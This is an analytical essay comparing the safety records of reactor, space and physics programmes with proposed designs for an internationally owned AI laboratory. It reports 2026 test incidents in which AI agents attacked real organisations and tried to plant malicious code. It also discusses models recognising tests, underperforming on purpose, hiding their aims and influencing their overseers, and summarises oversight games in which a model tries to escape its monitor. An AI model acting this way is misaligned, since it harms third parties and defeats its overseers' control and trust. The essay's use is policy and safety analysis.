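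In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began studying hazardous organisations that had few accidents. The organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them, according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Their examples included air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They found that leaders put safety first, people checked each other's work, everyone trained constantly, and staff could act on a danger without waiting for orders. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Weick and his colleagues also stressed a preoccupation with small failures and a willingness to let the most expert person decide, whatever their rank.

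Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* supports this more hopeful view. It reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy did not accept losses on the 1954 scale as normal for a dangerous technology. Better equipment, such as angled flight decks, probably explains part of the drop, and the totals are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both theories. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. He put manufacturing in the safest part of his chart, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' complexity from how often they failed, and the same circularity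 weakens explanations based on safety culture.

The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good safety records, so its studies cannot show how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. Leveson and colleagues add that the chosen organisations had unusual advantages. These organisations used stable technology that they understood almost completely, and an aircraft carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel a landing without losing a battle.

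On this account, both theories also wrongly equate reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its parts worked as specified. When its landing legs unfolded, they produced a signal similar to the one its software was programmed to recognise as touchdown, so the software shut off the engines too early. Chernobyl's control rods likewise raised the reactor's power because of their design, not because they had broken.

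The two navies provide the best evidence for the high-reliability side. Their reactors were broadly similar in complexity and coupling, so those properties cannot explain the difference in their safety records. Chernobyl and the two shuttle losses also fit Perrow's theory less well than they first appear to. Although the last seconds at Chernobyl were complex and fast, specialists had warned of the danger in all three cases, in time for a better organisation to act.

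The magnet accident gives Perrow's side better support. One bad joint led to an electric arc within a second, and then to damage that nobody had thought possible. Several precautions, such as NASA's O-ring pressure test and the reactor shutdown on *Thresher*, also had unwanted effects of the kind he and Sagan describe. Slotin's accident supports neither side, because one man holding a metal shell over a plutonium core is not a complex system.

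The cases therefore suggest that organisation makes a large difference and most of the worst accidents were avoidable. But the most successful organisation, Naval Reactors, worked with a simple design and had decades to learn about it. Unpleasant surprises were more common where the technology was new, as with Castle Bravo's lithium fuel, and no programme has shown that good habits alone can prevent them.

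### How little a few clean records prove

Suppose two independent programmes have finished without a catastrophe, and that each had the same chance p of having one. The chance of two clean records is (1 − p)². To find the highest value of p that is compatible with them at the 95 per cent level, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)² = 0.05

p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

Even if 78 per cent of such programmes ended in catastrophe, two in a row would escape it about one time in twenty. Two successes, with no other information, therefore rule out very little, although this does not make 78 per cent a likely figure.

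For n programmes the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls slowly:

| Independent programmes without a catastrophe | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

CERN and ITER are the only two intergovernmental projects among the cases, and counting them as two overstates the evidence, because European governments pay for much of both, the same French regulator has examined both, and ITER has yet to produce any fusion. If only CERN is counted, the limit is 95 per cent.

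The US Navy's 7,700 reactor-years of operation are strong evidence about Naval Reactors, but they are only one example of how a government might run a dangerous programme. All of those years depended on one organisation, with one set of rules and a handful of directors.

People can judge a programme by more than its record. Before anyone switched on the Large Hadron Collider, physicists had good reasons, based on cosmic rays and white dwarfs, to think that it would not destroy the Earth. Those reasons would have been just as good if a private company had owned the collider.

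None of the six explanations tested here perfectly separates the careful programmes from the careless ones, and even a perfect match would be weak evidence because it could arise by chance. Suppose there are three programmes of each kind, and three of the six share a characteristic purely by chance. There are 20 ways to choose three programmes out of six, so there is a 5 per cent chance that those three are the careful ones. Someone who tests six unrelated characteristics of this kind has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of finding at least one perfect match.

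### Hindsight, selection and confounding

After an accident, it is easy to see which warning mattered. Leveson and colleagues point out that operators who depart from procedures sometimes prevent accidents and sometimes cause them, and that often no one can tell which until later. Improvisation by the crew of K-19 kept a reactor accident from getting worse, while improvisation by the operators at Chernobyl helped cause one.

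It is fairer to judge decisions by what people could have known at the time. By that standard, the lithium error at Castle Bravo is easier to forgive than the decision to fire despite forecasts of wind blowing towards Rongelap. ITER is an especially useful case because its regulator's criticism did not depend on hindsight.

Selection bias is harder to correct. Historians are drawn to disasters and the Berkeley researchers looked for success, so hardly anyone has studied ordinary programmes with mediocre habits and no accident. If there are many of these, waived limits and ignored memoranda are less reliable signs of danger than the Chernobyl and NASA cases suggest. Counting smaller incidents gives researchers more data but introduces another bias, because managers may fail to notice or report them. In *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) had more than 19,000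 reports from French reactors but analysed only the kinds of event that plants always detect and declare. Otherwise, a rise in reported incidents could simply mean that staff had become more honest.

Ownership is also hard to separate from wealth, political system and technology. The Soviet reactor programme belonged to a one-party state that needed export income and had chosen a design with a dangerous flaw. Naval Reactors belonged to a rich democracy and used a simpler design. CERN's members were mostly rich democracies too, and its machine could not have contaminated a city. No rich democracy ran a reactor like Chernobyl's, and no private company ran one under Soviet rule, so we cannot tell from these cases how much each condition mattered. Comparing the two navies removes most of the difference in technology, but not the differences in wealth and political system. The American studies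 of water systems and power plants avoid differences between countries, but the dangers they cover are much smaller.

The history of nuclear regulation gives one clue about how the political system affects safety. Both superpowers first assigned reactor safety to an organisation that also wanted reactors built. Benson recounts that local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the US Atomic Energy Commission and won in 1971, which halted reactor licensing for 18 months. When a separate American regulator opened in 1975, the Soviet weapons ministry was still supervising itself, and Soviet citizens had no nuclear power law under which to challenge it.

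## What the record predicts for an internationally owned AI laboratory

The historical programmes did better when someone who understood the hazard and was not responsible for output could refuse the next step. To see whether a proposed AI laboratory would have such a person, it helps to ask who would review its safety, who could stop its work and what it would keep secret. Three designs for an internationally owned laboratory are detailed enough to answer these questions. A fourth design covers safety more thoroughly than the other three, but it is for a project owned by the United States alone.

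### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, modelled his plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced computer chips. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

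The draft treaty that Forethought published would allocate votes according to investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent, enough to settle most questions alone, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These include which company develops the AI, what limits to place on the principles it follows, and when to deploy a model. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently approve one alone, as long as it followed a scaling policy. That policy would set the safeguards that more capable systems require, and would itself need a two-thirds vote.

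The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of these countries agreed.

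MacAskill included these devices to prevent the United States from taking full control once the project had built AGI. A founder might also use a kill switch after a worrying safety test, but its leaders would probably hesitate because doing so would look like an accusation of betrayal. The draft treaty calls for extensive testing but creates no separate safety regulator.

Intelsat is good evidence that governments can build a valuable technology together, but poor evidence about safety, because a faulty communications satellite endangers hardly anyone. On safety, the proposed AI project is closer to the Space Shuttle, where a government programme hired a contractor to build the boosters and then decided for itself which of their faults to accept. Under the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would run the project day to day and other countries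 would influence only a few decisions. That should avoid the paralysis of the ITER Council, but the other members would rarely be present when someone waived a safety limit.

### MAGIC and a CERN for AI

Hausenloy and colleagues would make their consortium, MAGIC, the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and would have to prove these safe before slowly building stronger ones. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. None of the historical programmes had such a strict rule. But the proposal does not specify who would judge the proof, and it mentions a monitoring agency only once, without describing its powers.

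MAGIC, the consortium Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would be extremely secret. Scientists would work in separate compartments, on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for disclosing classified information. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large programme can keep secrets. The Manhattan Project is also the closest match for their proposal, because nobody outside it could check its safety calculations. They also mention a looser version, a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, which would be less secure but would allow one group to repeat another's safety calculations.

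The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a more open laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) estimates that it would cost €30 to €35 billion over three years. Its first members would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of government representatives would appoint the director and approve major decisions to build larger models or release them. A group of independent experts, the Scaling and Deployment Board, would advise these governments and audit safety. A second expert board would check that the laboratory kept to its mission and publish some of its findings. Managers could end a programme whose staff hid information without a clear security reason.

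The expert boards resemble CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advised the governments that owned the collider. The boards could warn but not forbid. The Scaling and Deployment Board would also audit a safety framework that it had helped write. Unlike CERN, the laboratory would probably be a body under EU law, so the European Commission would presumably regulate it under the EU's AI Act. The EU would also help pay for the laboratory, and the Commission might have a tie-breaking vote on its board. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

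*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out another design. Its 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers.

### Safety features for a project with one owner

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the US government should run such a project. Most of the features it describes would suit a laboratory with several owners just as well.

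Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated person. While on duty, that person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the pause would have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress would make the final decision.

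The board would also control hold points, where work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Technical teams would have to present a safety case before and after the main training run, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to new systems or data. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it.

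This arrangement combines the US Navy's separation of technical authority from output with the hold points that France imposed on ITER. Junior staff's right to call a halt is the feature most likely to exist only on paper, as it did at NASA. Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. A government that set up the project to beat a rival might not tolerate those pauses.

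| Design | Who reviews safety | Who can stop the work | What stays secret | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, under its own scaling policy | The US majority, or founders with kill switches | The models | Space Shuttle |
| MAGIC | Mainly the consortium | The consortium | Nearly everything | Manhattan Project |
| CERN for AI | Expert boards that advise the members | The members and the director | Only what security requires | CERN, but under EU law |
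| Centralised US project | An expert board, auditors and risk monitors | Technical staff at first, then the board; also the president | The core research, with edited public audits | US naval reactors, with ITER's hold points |

### Predictions that depend on the design

If several companies and countries each supply part of an AI system, the laboratory will probably be slow to fix faults that involve more than one supplier, as ITER was with its misshapen vessel sectors. French law at least made one body responsible for the whole ITER machine. MacAskill's laboratory would own the models, but a contractor would train them in data centres spread over several countries, and his draft treaty does not make anyone legally responsible for a dangerous result. This prediction rests mainly on ITER, so it is weaker than the others.

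Secrecy would hide precursor events from outsiders, and the laboratory's internal rules would determine whether it also hid them from staff. The US Navy shares the lessons of accidents with its staff despite its secrecy, but the Soviet weapons ministry did not. The compartments that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would make MAGIC more like the Soviet ministry, unless incident reports could pass freely between compartments.

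A regulator in the host state would help only if it had the expertise to find a problem and the power to refuse permission for the next step. ITER's regulator has that power, but CERN's host states largely lack it. An AI regulator might have the power but lack the expertise, because it would compete with rich companies for the same few specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had struggled to attract technical talent, although Britain's AI Security Institute had hired quickly.

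If the founders believe a rival is catching up, they will probably start granting exceptions to their own limits, as NASA did with its O-rings. MacAskill hopes to avoid this by giving the project a lead long enough that it could stop without being overtaken. To get that lead, he would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks more control later would be worth it. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after Germany surrendered.

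If one member held most of the votes, the laboratory would behave much like a national programme. That member would also be hard to discipline, since American regulators tend to fine public bodies less often than private ones.

### The private laboratories in 2026

A joint laboratory would replace or hire the companies that now build frontier AI, and their recent record is poor. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

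Another incident happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a state body, gave AI agents (systems that can act by themselves) a cybersecurity challenge. It ran the challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and misuse filters off, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. On 28 July the institute discovered that some agents had targeted real people and organisations.

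Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

The project's developer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute then searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and began building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls into future tests. It would have been better to have the monitoring and controls in July. The institute belongs to a government and has no product to sell, so the incident suggests that public ownership would not by itself make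 people careful.

The institute said its test conditions did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. According to iTnews, Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive cybersecurity work. But it supplies the model without the safety classifiers (automatic filters against misuse) that it builds into the more widely available Fable 5, so at least one test condition may be close to real use.

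Anthropic said it planned to assess the model's conduct in the British test. It had already examined four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible. Here a private company faced the problem of divided supply, because one organisation built the test and another had to explain the attacks. To look for more cases, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It found nothing else as serious, though this result depends partly on a model from the same family as those under suspicion.

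In October the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. According to Stanciuc, the Commission has so far only asked the companies for information and is still assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt.

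If the sceptical lawyers are right, the law is weakest at the stage where these systems did their damage. The same exemption could matter even more for a joint laboratory, which might do nearly all of its work as internal research. ITER's regulator, by contrast, can refuse permission before anyone switches the machine on.

There is no joint laboratory to compare the companies with, so these incidents do not show that companies are less careful than one would be. Outsiders know about the incidents only because the companies and the institute disclosed them. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, a week before the British discovery. The timing does not prove that one led to the other, but a published incident gives other developers a reason to check their own records. A laboratory as secret as MAGIC might have had the same accident without warning anyone.

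### Where the comparison with reactors and rockets fails

AI developers have no agreed theory for calculating a safety margin. They also have no natural evidence that a more powerful system would be harmless, as cosmic rays provided for the Large Hadron Collider. An independent regulator could therefore have ample power and still not know when to use it. French inspectors could measure ITER's vessel sectors and compare them with the drawings, but AI inspectors have no equivalent specification for the inside of a safe model, so they would often have to refuse permission on suspicion.

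AI systems also change far faster than reactors. The French regulator had a year to examine ITER's file on assembly, but an AI developer can alter its software every week. A regulator could tie hold points to a system's growth instead of its design. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how companies similarly promised in 2025 to run new tests each time a model's effective computation grew by a set factor. This measure includes better methods as well as computing power. The factor was 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind, so a tenfold increase would have triggered three rounds of testing at OpenAI and only one at Google DeepMind. A joint laboratory could settle on a single figure, but no theory yet shows which one is safe.

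The most unusual difference is that an AI system may behave differently during a test. NASA's engineers had misleading data about their O-rings, but an O-ring or a bad weld doesn't change because an inspector is present. Researchers have found evidence that models can recognise a test, deliberately perform badly on it or conceal their aims. If a newer model attacked less often when researchers replayed the British test, it might be better behaved, or it might only have recognised the test.

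An AI system might also influence the people who control it. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that the person who can halt training must avoid the model has no equivalent at a reactor. The Navy's engineers needed only independence from managers, but an AI laboratory's safety staff may also need protection from the system they are judging.

Some differences from the historical programmes favour AI. Halting a training run is technically simple, whereas ITER cannot easily undo a weld and astronauts could not leave a shuttle during ascent. Developers can keep a complete record of what an agent did. They can then rerun the same situation many times with one detail changed, which nobody could do with the Chernobyl accident. A careful AI laboratory could therefore learn much more from a precursor event than any of the historical programmes could, provided that the event was survivable and someone read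 the record.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that companies building superintelligence should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. His own estimate was 90 per cent. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for a global safety regime.

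The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, because sources disagree about the threshold Compton set for the atomic bomb. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, gives it as three in 100,000, while the Guardian gives one in three million. Pearl Buck, whose doubtful article is the source of the story, wrote three in a million. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest.

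Engels and colleagues do offer a method. They study whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one by making models play games against each other. One model plays a guard and the other tries to defeat it. They then give each model a rating for each role, as in chess, and calculate

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the guard's rating and H is its opponent's. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the guard should win about one game in eleven.

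In one game, a model hides a fault in a program and a second model, the guard, looks for it. In another, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens. Engels and colleagues also calculated the effect of supervising in steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

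They estimated the results for a system 400 points stronger in general ability than its first guard, using the best number of steps. Supervision would succeed 9.4 per cent of the time in the escape game, 10 per cent in the hidden-fault game and 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about detecting a liar. In a debate game, where the guard judges which of two models is right, it would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The failure rates in the first two games are close to Tegmark's 90 per cent and are probably its source.

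These numbers are far from being real estimates of the Compton constant. The models attacked because the researchers told them to, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. Acting out an escape is also different from carrying one out, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. The games roughly measure the chance that supervision fails if a system tries to defeat it. Estimating the chance of losing control also requires knowing how often a system would try. If supervision failed nine times in ten but only one system in a hundred tried, the constant would be about 0.9 per cent.

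Incidents and realistic tests could provide evidence about how often systems try. The British result of 10 bad runs in 122 is some evidence, but it came from one task with the usual safeguards off, and a single model produced most of the bad behaviour. Researchers would also have to extrapolate to systems more capable than any they had tested, and those systems might recognise the test. As with CERN's collider, the chance that the argument is wrong could easily be larger than the risk it estimates.

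Who does the calculation also matters. NASA's managers thought the shuttle was far safer than its engineers did. A figure agreed by several AI companies, or produced by a joint laboratory, would still come from organisations that wanted to proceed. The calculation would be more useful if a regulator could see the assumptions and ask a second team to repeat it. Even if the estimate was poor, people might then learn which assumption they most needed to test.

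Engels and colleagues add a useful point about time. If a laboratory faces the same risk p every time it builds a new system, and does so at intervals of τ, the time until it has an even chance of having lost control is

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If each new system carries a 10 per cent risk and the laboratory builds one every three months, the cumulative risk reaches 50 per cent after about 20 months. If it builds one every two years, that takes about 13 years. When the risks are small, a laboratory that builds systems half as often could accept about twice the risk from each and be no worse off. These figures are only a guide, because the real risk would probably change as systems became more capable.

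### Would joint ownership do better?

The best argument for joint ownership is that a sole laboratory could set a limit and keep to it. Several competing companies now produce new systems in quick succession, and none can slow the others by stopping alone. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

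A new treaty could also create controls that companies resist. ITER's founders accepted French nuclear safety law before they built anything, and an AI laboratory's founders could do the same. They would have selfish reasons to insist on checks, since each would worry about the others misusing the laboratory. And the incidents of 2026 make it hard to argue that the present arrangement is good enough.

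But governments can impose hold points on companies without owning them. They may regulate better as non-owners, because they would not have to answer to voters for delays to their own project. Having several competing companies also gives researchers more chances to discover a fault and more places to report it. If there were only one laboratory, a single mistaken theory of safety could shape every frontier system in the world. MacAskill himself worries that an international project would make worse decisions and concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated private development.

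Both sides tend to compare the best version of the arrangement they prefer with the probable version of the other. Well-regulated companies are as hypothetical as a well-run joint laboratory, since Europe's regulator has yet to open its first formal case over the summer's incidents. If governments fail to regulate companies properly because they are too weak or too eager to have AI, they may well bring the same faults to a laboratory of their own.

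The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the laboratory would have no rivals. Hausenloy and colleagues assume a global ban on rival projects but do not address whether governments would accept one. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept that. If China stayed out and kept building, the laboratory would have a rival from the start. It would lose much of the extra time that is the main reason for creating it, and its members would have a new reason to keep its accidents secret.
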